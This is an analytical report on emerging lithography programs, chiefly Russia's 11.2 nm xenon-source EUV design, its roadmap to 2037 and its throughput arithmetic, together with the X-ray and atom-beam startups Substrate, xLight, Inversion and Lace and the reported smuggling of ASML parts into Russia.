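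The new wavelength requires new mirrors. ASML's mirrors use alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, but silicon absorbs strongly at wavelengths below 12.4 nm. Beryllium stays fairly transparent down to about 11.1 nm, so 11.2 nm is just inside its useful range. The institute has made ruthenium and beryllium mirrors that reflect up to 72.2% of the light, compared with a record of 70.15% for molybdenum and silicon, but it measured that figure at 11.4 nm rather than 11.2 nm. Beryllium is toxic, and Chkhalo says European restrictions on working with it have kept it out of ASML's mirrors. His institute has a special laboratory for it.

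A shorter wavelength also allows a smaller NA. In the Rayleigh formula, ASML's 13.5 nm light and NA of 0.33 give a half-pitch of 13 nm at a k1 of about 0.32. With 11.2 nm light, an NA of 0.27 gives the same half-pitch at almost the same k1. The mirrors are aspheric, meaning their surfaces depart from a simple sphere. The most complicated parts of that departure grow with the eighth to twelfth power of the aperture. Chkhalo expects these parts to shrink by a factor of four to nine with the smaller NA, which would make the mirrors easier to polish.

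### Where 60 wafers an hour comes from

Chkhalo starts from an ASML machine that exposes 160 wafers an hour and compares how much light each design delivers to the resist. The table below uses his figures. The light reflects off ten mirrors, four that illuminate the mask and six that project the image, as well as the collector and the mask. The gas lock is gas that shields the optics from the plasma but also absorbs some of the light.

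| Factor | ASML | Russian design | Ratio | Basis of the Russian figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser power | 21.5 kW | 3.6 kW | 0.167 | Hoped for; about 1 kW existed in 2024 |
| Conversion of laser energy to usable EUV | 6% | 3% | 0.50 | Middle of measured values of 2–4% |
| Collector reflectivity | 41% | 65% | 1.59 | Expected from a simpler design |
| Gas lock transmission | 57% | 80% | 1.40 | Calculated |
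| Ten mirrors | 69% each | 72% each | 1.53 | Measured on laboratory mirrors |
| Mask reflectivity | 66% | 70% | 1.06 | Expected |
| Absorption in the resist | 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 | Calculated |

The ratios multiply to about 0.36, and 0.36 × 160 is about 58 wafers an hour, so the estimate of 60 follows from its inputs. Only the figures for the mirrors and the conversion efficiency come from direct measurements. With the 1 kW laser that existed in 2024, the same calculation gives about 16 wafers an hour.

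The mirrors' small advantage compounds because each mirror reflects only the light left by the one before it. Ten mirrors at 69% pass 2.4% of the light, while ten at 72% pass 3.7%. Chkhalo found no published value for the mirrors in ASML's lenses and took 69% as an upper estimate. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) gives a range of about 68 to 70%. Chkhalo's comparison would yield 67 wafers an hour at 68% and 50 at 70%.

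Conversion efficiency is even less certain. Theory suggests that xenon could reach 7.5%, which would raise the estimate to about 145 wafers an hour, but Chkhalo acknowledges that no experiment has confirmed that efficiency. At 2%, the low end of the measurements, the planned laser would support 39 wafers an hour and the existing one 11.

The resist figure depends on silicon, which absorbs strongly at 11.2 nm. That absorption is a problem in mirrors, but a resist responds only to the light it absorbs, and a 50 nm layer of the common plastic resist PMMA absorbs only 23% of the light ASML uses. Chkhalo therefore proposes resists that contain silicon. A small drawback is that each photon at 11.2 nm carries a fifth more energy than one at ASML's wavelength, so the same absorbed dose contains fewer photons, and random differences between neighbouring features become slightly larger.

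The calculation treats throughput as proportional to light and leaves out the time it takes to load and move wafers. If the Russian stages were as quick as ASML's, the estimate would be a little too low. ASML's current machine, the NXE:3800E, exposes 220 wafers an hour. Chkhalo argues that a fab with a smaller market doesn't need that speed, because EUV prints only a few critical layers on each chip.

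### What exists in the laboratory

The institute has published the design and first results of a test stand for the xenon source (Perekalov, Guseva and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental stand for studying the characteristics of powerful laser-plasma sources*). The stand's laser delivers pulses of up to 0.7 joules ten times a second, an average of 7 W, which is about a five-hundredth of the power in Chkhalo's estimate. The best conversion efficiency was about 2%.

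That 2% figure is hard to compare with the 3% in the table. The researchers counted light across a band 4% wide, but the machine's optics would pass a band only 2% wide, so some of the light they counted would be lost. However, they consider the 2% figure a lower estimate, because their mirror did not capture the full 4% band.

The experiments also showed drawbacks to using xenon. Efficiency rose when the laser hit the jet closer to the nozzle, where the gas is densest, but ions from the plasma wear the nozzle away, so the group took most measurements 0.6 mm from it. Xenon also absorbs the light it emits. Even with three large vacuum pumps, leftover gas in the chamber absorbed about 8% of the light over one metre. The gas is expensive, and the group plans to collect and reuse it.

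A production source would fire thousands of times a second, too fast for a valve to open and close between pulses. The jet would have to run continuously, and the pumps would have to remove much more gas. Perekalov and colleagues planned tests with a laser firing at least 1,000 times a second. *Измерение конверсионной эффективности лазерно-плазменного источника* (Guseva, Nechay and colleagues, June 2026) compares different nozzles, but all of them still use a pulsed valve, so the step to continuous flow was evidently not complete in the published work by then.

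The institute next plans to build the Alpha-Machine, a demonstration EUV lithography tool it is developing with the Institute of Applied Physics, also in Nizhny Novgorod. Abramov, Golubev and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme ultraviolet radiation source based on xenon plasma*, worked out the theory of its source. They found that the glowing plasma spreads well beyond the laser's focus, because its radiation ionises the surrounding gas and heat then flows outwards. They conclude that xenon could match the efficiency of existing commercial sources.

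According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki summarising the project's February 2025 paper in *Physical Review Applied*, the source would average 5 W of EUV light at 1,500 pulses a second, enough for a demonstration. The researchers think 30,000 pulses a second is feasible, which would bring it to 100 W if each pulse stayed equally strong. Chkhalo's 60-wafer machine needs about 47 W where the light enters the optics, judging by the first four ratios in the table and ASML's 250 W. At 5 W, the Alpha-Machine would have roughly a tenth of the light this production design needs.

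Work by other groups makes the xenon source more credible. *Laser-excited Xe plasma as a radiation source for lithography* (Kalmykov and Butorin, 2024) reviews work at the Ioffe Institute in St Petersburg, where Kalmykov's group has measured an efficiency of 3.8%. Laser Focus World's *Laser-driven xenon plasma emitting at 11.2 nm* (2019) had already described xenon as a possible way to simplify EUV machines. The main uncertainty is whether the source can run at high power for months.

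### The roadmap to 2037

The institute's current schedule became public in September 2025. Lee and Kuo report in *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development* that Dmitry Kuznetsov, who has a doctorate in data science, posted it on X. Tom's Hardware details each stage in *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*.

| | 2026–2028 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
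| Chip generation | 40 nm | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | Below 10 nm |
| Mirrors in the projection lens | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Overlay | 10 nm | 5 nm | 2 nm |
| Exposure field | Up to 3 × 3 mm | 26 × 0.5 mm | Up to 26 × 2 mm |
| Wafers per hour | More than 5 | More than 50 | More than 100 |

The machine's 3 × 3 mm field is so small that an 814 mm² AI chip, the size of Nvidia's H100, would need about 90 side-by-side exposures for every layer the machine printed. Wires that cross from one exposure to the next have to meet at the seam, and an overlay error of 10 nm is a quarter of the width of a 40 nm line. Each exposure also needs a different piece of the circuit, so the machine would have to move to a new part of the mask each time, rather like Planar's stepper for electronic tags.

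The small field makes even five wafers an hour demanding. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 3,500 such fields, so the machine would have a fifth of a second for each one. The Progress STP-350 seems to take just under a second per field, so a wafer would take it about an hour. The target would be easier to meet with smaller wafers, and the roadmap's published details don't include the wafer size for this stage. Chkhalo intended the first machine for testing parts and developing resists, and it could do both without making large chips.

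The fields in the later stages are slits that a scanner sweeps across the wafer. A slit 26 mm wide could print an H100-sized chip in one pass if the scan were long enough, as it is on ASML's machines. The second stage also needs less laser power, because leaving out two mirrors nearly doubles the light that gets through. Chkhalo's assumptions imply that a laser of about 1.6 kW could support 50 wafers an hour.

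The last machine goes well beyond the 2024 design. In the preprint, Chkhalo aimed for more than 60 wafers an hour, and raising this to 100 would take a laser of about 6.2 kW if nothing else improved. According to Tom's Hardware, the roadmap's resolution eventually reaches 9 nm. If that means half-pitch, a lens with an NA of 0.27 can't reach it, because its single-exposure limit is 10.4 nm. The NA would have to be at least 0.31, or about 0.39 at the k1 that Chkhalo used. That would remove much of the saving from a smaller lens.

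### Can the institute make the lens?

The mirrors' shape may be a bigger obstacle than their reflectivity. Chkhalo reports that the institute can polish a mirror to its intended shape with a root-mean-square error of 0.6 to 0.8 nm, or 1/18 to 1/14 of the wavelength. He concludes that this meets the Maréchal criterion, a standard test of whether an optical system forms a nearly perfect image.

But the criterion limits the error in the light after it has passed through the whole lens. A bump on a mirror shifts the reflected light by twice the bump's height, and the errors of successive mirrors accumulate. If they are independent, six mirrors with errors of 0.7 nm produce a total error of 2 × 0.7 × √6, or about 3.4 nm. At a wavelength of 11.2 nm, the limit is 0.8 nm, so each mirror would have to be accurate to about 0.16 nm, or 0.28 nm in the two-mirror lens of the first machine. Careful alignment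 can cancel part of the error, but it probably can't reduce it by a factor of four.

### Stages, masks and yield

The wafer stages are the least developed part of the plan. The best placement figure Planar has published for its steppers is 50 nm, while the roadmap starts at 10 nm and ends at 2 nm. Modern scanners use magnetically levitated stages, whose accuracy comes from sensors and fast control of many motor coils. Even Russia's 130 nm machine is a stepper, not a scanner. Chkhalo argues that the stage problem can be solved because Russia has strong research schools in electric drives and optical measurement. He may be right, but he doesn't describe a working stage, though he does describe working mirrors and a working source.

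Masks are somewhat further along. An EUV mask is a layered mirror, and a flaw buried inside it can spoil the reflection without showing on the surface, so inspecting the mask requires EUV light. Chkhalo's institute has a prototype microscope for this, but it works at a wavelength of 13.8 nm, and the size of its camera's pixels limits its resolution to 140 nm. He says its optics could reach about 30 nm. The institute also has a test stand for resists, described in Lopatin, Luchin and colleagues' *Стенд для тестирования чувствительных к экстремальному ультрафиолетовому излучению фоторезистов* (2024).

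Tom's Hardware objects that 11.2 nm is not an industry standard, so Russia would need its own mirrors, polishing tools, light source, resist and much else. ASML's suppliers make none of these for that wavelength. Chkhalo essentially replies that the simpler machine is worth the effort. He also expects to sell it to foreign chipmakers that can't afford ASML's prices, which would spread the cost.

It is too early to estimate yield, because only long runs on real wafers could show how often the machine would stop and what defects it would produce. Xenon should help by keeping the mirrors and masks clean, but it also produces fast ions that can erode the mirrors. Chkhalo would slow the ions with another gas, which might absorb some light.

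Russia's small market was one of his main reasons for not copying ASML, but it is a problem for his own machine too. A set of masks for an advanced chip can cost $10 million or more. For a run of 1,000 chips, that is at least $10,000 per chip before any wafers are processed. A cheaper machine would not reduce this cost.

### Money and competing projects

Public funding so far seems to be for research. Perekalov and colleagues built their stand under the institute's state assignment, and the Russian Science Foundation, which awards research grants, supported the experiments. Abramov credited another of the foundation's grants in a 2024 lecture on the source's theory. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a contract to build the EUV machine itself. The state is paying 5.55 billion roubles to develop the much simpler 130 nm stepper, so an EUV program would presumably need several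 times that.

An earlier version of the plan was much more ambitious. *ASML gets stiff competition from Russia* (van Gerven) reported that the Institute of Applied Physics would have a first test machine by 2024, a second by 2026 and a fully working one in 2028. The current roadmap, with a modest first machine due by 2028, is easier to believe.

Other Russian groups are pursuing different designs. Researchers in Novosibirsk want to use the SKIF synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays, for a machine called Orel-7, which would work at a wavelength of only 0.7 nm. www1.ru (2026) reports that its developers hope to get past the 28 nm generation. The program of the Institute of Semiconductor Physics' *I Конференция-семинар «Физические проблемы технологии рентгеновской литографии»* (2026) lists Orel-7 as a design proposal. Chkhalo and colleagues have also explored alternatives.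 They tried a microwave-heated plasma (2018), which gave only 0.3 W at 13 to 17 nm with xenon, and later proposed a synchrotron machine with a changeable mask (2023).

Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, could be the most useful partner. Abachy, a semiconductor news site, quotes a scientist named Sergeev as saying that Rosatom already has lasers of several kilowatts and could combine them with the Nizhny Novgorod mirrors. The xenon source also needs laser pulses a few nanoseconds long, each carrying tens to hundreds of millijoules, so high average power alone would not be enough.

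## Which other countries have lithography programs?

Outside Russia, Belarus and China, the best-documented newcomers are two startups in the United States and one in Norway, none of which sells a machine. Substrate, in San Francisco, has published images of very fine patterns that it says it printed with X-rays. Lace Lithography, in Bergen, is developing a machine that uses helium atoms instead of light. Inversion Semiconductor, also in San Francisco, has a design and a small government award.

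A program counts here if it aims to build a complete machine for patterning wafers but has no production scanners at customers' sites. A company that makes only a part, such as a light source, does not count but is worth naming if it could go on to build the rest. The slow electron-beam writers that several firms sell to research laboratories do not count either, because they add almost nothing to chip supply.

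Programs fall into four classes: announcements, laboratory results, prototypes and products. An announcement is a plan without a published result. A laboratory result is a pattern or measurement from an experiment. Prototypes and products are complete machines, as in the Russian program, though start-ups tend to use "prototype" more loosely.

### Substrate's X-ray machine

Substrate has the most money of the three. SiliconANGLE's *Substrate raises $100M to do the impossible and reinvent the chipmaking industry* (2025) lists backers including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that funds technology for American defence and intelligence agencies. The $100 million round valued the company at $1 billion. Substrate had a team of about 50 at the time, according to heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*.

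Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed outside analysis of Substrate in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say the analysts who wrote the technical part had no access to its confidential information. They report that Substrate plans to install its machines in its own American fabs and sell chips, not the machines. Substrate told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, that it uses no outside lithography tools or intellectual property. If both statements are true, no vendor's sales records would include these machines.

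The light comes from a particle accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* pieces together the process from the company's brief description. Radio-frequency cavities accelerate electrons almost to the speed of light. The electrons then fly through a row of magnets whose poles alternate, which makes them swerve from side to side and give off X-rays. A standard formula gives the wavelength:

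wavelength = magnet period × (1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

Here γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest (0.511 million electronvolts, or MeV), and K measures the strength of the magnets. Substrate has not disclosed its wavelength, but Tom's Hardware thinks it is probably between 1 and 10 nm. If it is 5 nm, and the magnets have an ordinary period of 2 cm and an ordinary K of 1, then γ has to be about 1,730 and each electron needs about 885 MeV. An accelerator that adds 30 MeV per metre would be about 30 metres long.

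That is hard to reconcile with some reports of the machine's size. IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC* describes a car-sized tool. According to heise, the accelerator is built into the lithography machine. Patel and colleagues instead describe a light source on the scale of an entire fab, and say Substrate is deliberately keeping the details vague. Perhaps only the part that exposes the wafer is the size of a car. The size matters to anyone searching for such a machine, because a 30-metre accelerator needs a shielded hall.

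### How could it form an image?

Engineers have long known how to make X-rays. Researchers at MIT first used them to make working devices in 1972, and IBM built chips with them in the 1990s. The main difficulty was the optics. SPIE's *Proximity X-ray Lithography* explains that no known material makes image-forming lenses or mirrors at these wavelengths. Engineers therefore held the mask a few micrometres above the wafer and printed its shadow.

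The mask's shadow blurs because the light spreads out in the gap between the mask and the wafer. The blur is very roughly the square root of the wavelength times the gap, so 1 nm X-rays crossing a gap of 5 micrometres would blur by about 70 nm. Reducing the blur to 12 nm, the size of the features Substrate has shown, would require a gap of about 0.14 micrometres. Holding a fragile mask that close to a moving wafer would risk damaging it.

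Substrate says it uses a series of polished optics. These are probably mirrors that the X-rays strike at a very shallow angle, because most materials absorb X-rays at steeper angles. Researchers already use such mirrors in X-ray microscopes and other instruments. It is unclear whether anyone can make enough of them, accurately enough, to project sharp images over a useful field.

The company's description also doesn't mention a mask. Heise and Tom's Hardware wondered whether the machine might write patterns directly with a focused beam, which would severely limit its speed. A 300 mm wafer holds about 490 trillion spots measuring 12 × 12 nm. A beam that exposed a billion spots a second would take nearly six days to cover one layer of one wafer, and matching the pace of an EUV scanner would take well over ten thousand such beams. Substrate says it can print every layer of an advanced chip at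 high throughput, so it presumably either has a mask or plans to use a very large number of beams.

### What Substrate has printed

According to IO+, Substrate solved a vibration problem in early 2024 by adjusting the air conditioning, and then printed tiny patterns repeatedly. It has held demonstrations at American national laboratories and at its own site. In October 2025 it published two microscope images. One shows lines 12 nm wide, with 13 nm gaps between the facing ends of lines. The other shows round holes, of the kind that connect wiring layers, at least 30 nm apart from centre to centre.

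A line's width is a poor guide to resolution, although headlines compared the 12 nm figure with ASML's best machines. Patel and colleagues point out that the spaces between the lines are 24 nm wide, so the pattern repeats every 36 nm. Its half-pitch is therefore 18 nm. ASML's ordinary EUV machines reach 13 nm. The holes correspond to a half-pitch of 15 nm. Substrate may not have been trying to print the densest pattern it could, but it has not published anything denser.

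The gaps between line ends are more impressive. Tom's Hardware puts the comparable gap for today's standard EUV scanners at about 25 nm in a single exposure. Patel and colleagues consider the results to be in the same class as those of ASML's High NA machines. They had also seen an unpublished image of a dense, complex structure, and several outside contacts had told them the tool was genuine.

Substrate's other figures are harder to assess. It reports an overlay of 1.6 nm or better, somewhat worse than the 0.9 nm that ASML achieves even between two different machines. It also says the width of its features varies by 0.25 nm across a wafer, compared with 0.7 nm for ASML's NXE:3800E. Patel and colleagues describe a variation that small as beyond what chipmakers can normally measure. The machine could be exceptional, or Substrate could have measured something else.

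These are laboratory results, as defined above. The light for wafers exposed at a national laboratory may have come from that laboratory's accelerator. If so, the images would be evidence about the optics but would show little about Substrate's own light source. No outside group has published a test of the complete machine.

### What the critics find missing

The harshest criticism of Substrate has come from an analyst at Fox Chapel Research, who compared it to a fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* summarises his case. He thought the published patterns were elementary compared with ASML's samples and saw none of the usual lithography equipment in photographs of the laboratory. He also objected that the founders, James and Oliver Proud, had no experience in semiconductors, and that James Proud's previous product, a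 sleep tracker, got very poor reviews.

The founders' record is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't explain the images. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, was calmer but still sceptical. He noted that a little-known firm with no product for sale had received extraordinary press coverage and was valued at about one two-thousandth of ASML and TSMC combined.

The technical objections to Substrate's approach are more useful. Neither published image shows one layer aligned on top of another, and a working chip needs dozens of aligned layers. Patel and colleagues could not tell whether the patterns they saw were in the resist or already etched into the material below. The difference matters because etching can roughen a clean line. Existing resists suit EUV light, so Substrate will probably need new ones, along with masks that survive X-rays. The radiation can also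 pass through the resist and damage transistors already on the wafer.

Shorter wavelengths also worsen the shortage of photons that slightly affects Russia's 11.2 nm design. An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts (eV), and one at 6.5 nm carries about 190 eV. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,900 EUV photons land on a 12 nm square, compared with about 1,400 at 6.5 nm. Random variation in that number rises from 1.8% to 2.7%. This increase matters because the resist absorbs only some of the photons, and a chip has billions of features that all have to print. Each absorbed photon also knocks loose electrons that travel a short way through the resist and blur the pattern, and this blur grows with the photon's energy.

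Substrate also says it will produce advanced wafers for around $10,000 by 2030, when it expects them to cost $100,000 elsewhere. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5 nm process under the most favourable assumptions and found that the tool would cut the cost of a wafer by only 25%. They think the machine might cost about $40 million, a tenth of the price of a High NA system, but lithography is only part of the cost of a wafer.

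In their best case, Substrate reaches volume production around the end of the decade. ASML's history suggests a longer wait. Its EUV machines took 12 years to go from an early demonstration tool in 2006 to mass production in 2018. If Substrate took as long from its first repeatable prints, it would reach mass production in 2036.

### Two more accelerator companies

xLight, a Californian company chaired by the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, is seeking more money than Substrate has raised, but it makes only a light source. Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reported that it was in talks to raise $350 million. Its accelerator would drive a free-electron laser, in which the electrons bunch together and emit far more light than they would separately. One such source, installed outside a fab, could supply up to 20 of ASML's scanners in place of their tin-droplet sources. By October 2025 xLight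 was still building its first working prototype and had not exposed a wafer.

xLight says its laser could eventually reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm. Existing scanners work only at 13.5 nm, so using the shorter wavelengths would require new optics and resists, as it does for Russia's 11.2 nm design. At that point xLight or a partner would be developing a new lithography machine. For now its plans depend on ASML, and anything it sells should end up attached to scanners that appear in ASML's records.

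Inversion Semiconductor is at a much earlier stage. Li (2026), in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*, describes a platform that the company says will offer shorter wavelengths and higher throughput than EUV. A powerful laser turns a gas into plasma, and electrons from the plasma pass through magnets and emit light. This method could replace the long row of cavities, although the laser takes up a space about 30 metres long and 5 to 10 metres wide. 快科技's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reports that Inversion has received $500,000 from two start-up investors and shares a $750,000 government award with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The company says it is several years from a test machine.

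Its target of 500 million light pulses a second is also somewhat doubtful. If each pulse needed its own laser shot of just one millijoule, the laser would have to average 500 kW, more than 20 times the power of the laser in ASML's EUV source. Inversion may have a way to get many pulses from each shot, but without one the target is unrealistic.

Other groups are working on parts of the same problem. Tom's Hardware mentions researchers at Johns Hopkins University and in Japan, and heise mentions General Atomics, an American company developing compact accelerators for industry. None of these counts as a program yet, because an accelerator or an experiment still needs much more development to become a machine that can align and expose wafers.

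### Lace's beam of atoms

Lace Lithography has raised about $60 million since 2023, according to SemiWiki. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that its latest round brought in $40 million, with Microsoft's venture fund among the investors. Nysnø, a Norwegian state investment company, put in €1 million (Nysnø, 2026), and a Spanish state fund also took part.

Atoms are attractive for lithography because of their short wavelength. A moving atom behaves like a wave, and a helium atom travelling at a kilometre per second has a wavelength of about 0.1 nm, less than a hundredth of that of EUV light. Its kinetic energy is only about 0.02 eV, too little to change a resist. Lace therefore uses metastable atoms, which store about 20 eV and release it when they touch a surface. Because the energy stays at the surface, the beam should not harm transistors underneath, but it can probably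 expose only a very thin resist, which makes deep patterns difficult to etch.

Published descriptions of how Lace forms the pattern differ. Clarke, in *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL*, calls it direct patterning without a mask. Atomico, Lace's lead investor, says the last hard problem was designing the mask, and that Lace solved it with an algorithm that speeds up the calculation by more than 15 orders of magnitude. Atomico's account would fit a mask made from a plate full of tiny holes. The atoms would pass through the holes, interfere like waves, and form the desired pattern on the other side. The difficult calculation would be working out where to put the holes.

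Lace's chief executive, Bodil Holst, told Reuters that the method could make features ten times smaller than is possible today. Cherney and Nellis report that Lace has built prototype systems, but they don't say how fine a pattern it has printed or how many wafers it can expose. The number of wafers may well be low, because an intense beam of atoms is much harder to make than an intense beam of light. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* that the company will use the money to move from experimental setups to industrial systems, which suggests that it does not yet have a complete machine for handling wafers. Lace hopes to place a test tool in a pilot fab around 2029 and to reach the market in the 2030s.

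Governments have begun to treat the technology as sensitive. In August 2026 Britain made a final order under its National Security and Investment Act concerning Lace's acquisition of patent applications and know-how from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property*, 2026). Such an order can block a deal or attach conditions to it. It also creates a public record of who owns the technology long before a machine exists.

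### How the programs compare

| Program | Country | Class | What exists | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | United States | Laboratory result | 12 nm lines repeating every 36 nm; holes 30 nm apart | October 2025, Patel and colleagues |
| Lace Lithography | Norway | Laboratory result | Experimental helium-beam systems; test tool planned for about 2029 | March 2026, Cherney and Nellis |
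| Inversion Semiconductor | United States | Announcement | Design and early funding | August 2026, 快科技 |
| xLight (light source only) | United States | Announcement | First prototype source under construction in 2025; $350 million sought | June 2026, Dina |

None of the four has reached the prototype or product class. The joint Russian and Belarusian program is more mature, with a machine on sale, but its patterns are more than ten times coarser than Substrate's. Ranking these programs by resolution instead of maturity would nearly reverse their order.

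The table is incomplete. It leaves India, South Korea, Taiwan, Iran and North Korea unclassified, which does not mean they have no program. South Korea and Taiwan have large chip industries and many equipment suppliers, and India is subsidising its first big fabs. Iran and North Korea face sanctions, so they have much the same motive as Russia to build their own tools. State programs may also be harder to find than start-ups, which publicise themselves in English to attract investors. A state program may leave traces only in local tenders and trade journals. Russia's electron-beam machine, for example, came to light through a tender to transport it.

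### National makers that disappeared

Few past programs lasted as independent makers. GCA, a Massachusetts company, introduced the first commercially successful stepper in 1978 and dominated the early market. Nikon and Canon overtook it during the 1980s. The American conglomerate General Signal bought GCA in 1988 and closed it in 1993.

Silicon Valley Group, another American company, took over the lithography business of the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer in 1990 and became an early seller of scanners. ASML, a Dutch company, bought it in 2001, leaving the United States without a large scanner maker. Patel and colleagues argue that the purchase helped ASML win the contest to license EUV technology. Much of that technology had come from American national laboratories and a public-private consortium, and ASML went on to use it in its machines.

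Carl Zeiss Jena in East Germany is the closest parallel to the Russian and Belarusian program. The state-owned company built steppers for a domestic chip industry that export controls had cut off from Western equipment. Its steppers were well engineered, but their only buyers were East German chipmakers, which failed after reunification in 1990 exposed them to much cheaper imports. The West German Zeiss company took over part of the business, and most of the rest became Jenoptik.

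These cases show that lithography machines can stay in use long after their manufacturers close. University laboratories were still running GCA steppers decades after the company closed, with spare parts and records scattered among several owners. The cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they leave out companies that survived, such as ASML, which began in 1984 as a small venture with few customers.

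Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company with a Moscow affiliate, failed more recently. It spent years developing a machine that wrote on wafers with thousands of electron beams at once, but it went bankrupt in December 2018, and ASML bought its patents. The Moscow affiliate had made tiny lens components for the machine and continued after the bankruptcy with other products. It is the Mapper factory that is due to receive the first Progress STP-350.

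## What holds the Russian program back, and how fast could it advance?

Russian chipmakers rely mostly on old foreign machines, the best of which print finer patterns than anything ZNTC and Planar have finished. The joint program lacks precise enough lenses and stages, depends on imported materials, and has few customers to pay for the next machine. At its present pace, a Russian-built immersion scanner might start printing chips for sale in about 2040, with a plausible range from 2036 to the mid-2040s. Russia may never build one, since its published plans seem to skip immersion scanners.

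### What Russian fabs run on

Russia's two main chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, make chips at 250 to 90 nm. TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Completed the Manufacturing of a Lithography Machine* (2024) also credits Mikron with 65 nm. This is doubtful because Mikron made 65 nm samples in 2013 but never mass-produced them, and the same article lists 65 nm as a Russian goal for 2026.

Both companies use machines from ASML's PAS 5500 family, whose capabilities vary widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*, the PAS 5500/100D, which uses 365 nm light, prints 400 nm patterns, while the PAS 5500/1150C, which uses 193 nm light, prints patterns as small as 90 nm. ASML's *Refurbished systems* lists both steppers and scanners in the family. An inspector who knew only that a fab had "a PAS 5500" would therefore know very little about what it could print.

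A third company, NM-Tech, took over the plant of Angstrem-T, an Angstrem spin-off that went bankrupt in 2019. Little is publicly known about which node it has reached.

Nobody has published a count of the ASML machines in Russia. ASML says it sold few there even before the sanctions. DutchNews.nl's *Russians have Dutch chip making machine for weapons* (2024) reports that the newspaper Trouw found at least one, dating from the late 1990s, and concluded that chips in Russian drones shot down over Ukraine most likely came from an ASML machine. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024) cites public registers and media reports as evidence that Russian fabs have several versions of ASML's PAS 5500.

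Even if the new 130 nm stepper passes every test, it will not let Mikron make more advanced chips, because Mikron has been making 90 nm chips since the early 2010s. The stepper would be more useful as a backup that could take over some of the work when an old ASML machine breaks down and the fab can't find a replacement part.

None of these fabs makes advanced processors. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) says they make microcontrollers, specialised military and industrial processors, and some other products. Even Russian weapons need more advanced chips. According to heise online's *Chip production*, researchers found Texas Instruments signal processors made at 40 nm and finer in misfired Russian cruise missiles.

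### Parts and machines that arrive despite sanctions

European Union sanctions forbid the sale of PAS 5500 machines and their spare parts to Russia, but the parts reportedly still get there. Sterling (2024), in *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw*, reported for Reuters that Trouw had seen customs documents for 170 imports of the parts in 2022 and 2023. Russian trading firms had bought them through Chinese middlemen, whom Trouw could not trace. Reuters could not verify the story independently, and ASML said it had sent nothing to Russia in recent years.

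Ekonomichna Pravda, a Ukrainian business newspaper, had found much the same eight months earlier. One importer of ASML equipment, AK Microtech, came under Western sanctions in July 2023. In August a different firm, Krafttek, began declaring ASML goods, and by late December it had imported 16 types worth $1.8 million. They included a gas-line control unit and a "template control panel", which is probably for masks, since Russian uses the same word for "template" and "mask". The parts came from dismantled machines about 20 years old, which dealers in countries such as Singapore and South Korea sell online.

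Both investigations rely on Russian customs data, so they are not fully independent, but importers have little reason to invent purchases of sanctioned goods. Ekonomichna Pravda compares the trade to reassembling Lego, but says Krafttek's list would not be enough for a complete production line. The items on the list seem better suited to maintaining existing machines than to assembling new ones.

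Whole machines of other kinds also get through to Russia. C4ADS (2025), an American group that investigates illicit trade, traced a used plasma etcher made by the American company Applied Materials to NM-Tech. A Russian firm declared the machine on 1 December 2023, having bought it from a Hong Kong company in a shipment that started in Taiwan. On 26 December NM-Tech imported an Applied Materials etcher with the same net weight, 5,932 kg, from a Belarusian firm. The matching weight is the main evidence that the two etchers were the same machine. C4ADS could not establish who had sent it from Taiwan.

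The Insider's *Businessman with interests in Germany bypassed sanctions by exporting U.S. lithography machines* covers a similar trade, but the machines were etchers, despite the headline. A count of Russia's lithography tools based on news headlines would therefore have been several too high.

Old lithography tools come up for sale, and some are better than anything Russia builds. Infineon's *Manufacturer*, a page on the German chipmaker's surplus site, lists a 193 nm ASML scanner from the 65 nm generation with only one working wafer stage. Infineon could not legally sell it to Russia, but a machine may pass through several owners after its first resale. Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia* (2024) reports that the historian Chris Miller thinks governments may eventually require exporters to track the location of sensitive chip equipment.

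The smuggling seems to keep Russian fabs running without letting them grow. In *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, Miller found little evidence that Russian chipmakers had increased their output, probably because export controls limit their access to Western tools and materials. He considers their need for Western spare parts a choke point that governments should exploit further.

### The ASML espionage case

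On 10 July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a 43-year-old Russian, who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison. Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) reports that the court convicted him of computer intrusion and of illegally giving technical assistance to Russia. He had shared files through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary of the judgment, *Netherlands* (2025).

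The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks and, as Newsday reported, of taking payment. The lack of evidence of payment also shortened his sentence. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage* adds that he denied the charges and cannot enter the Netherlands for 20 years after his release.

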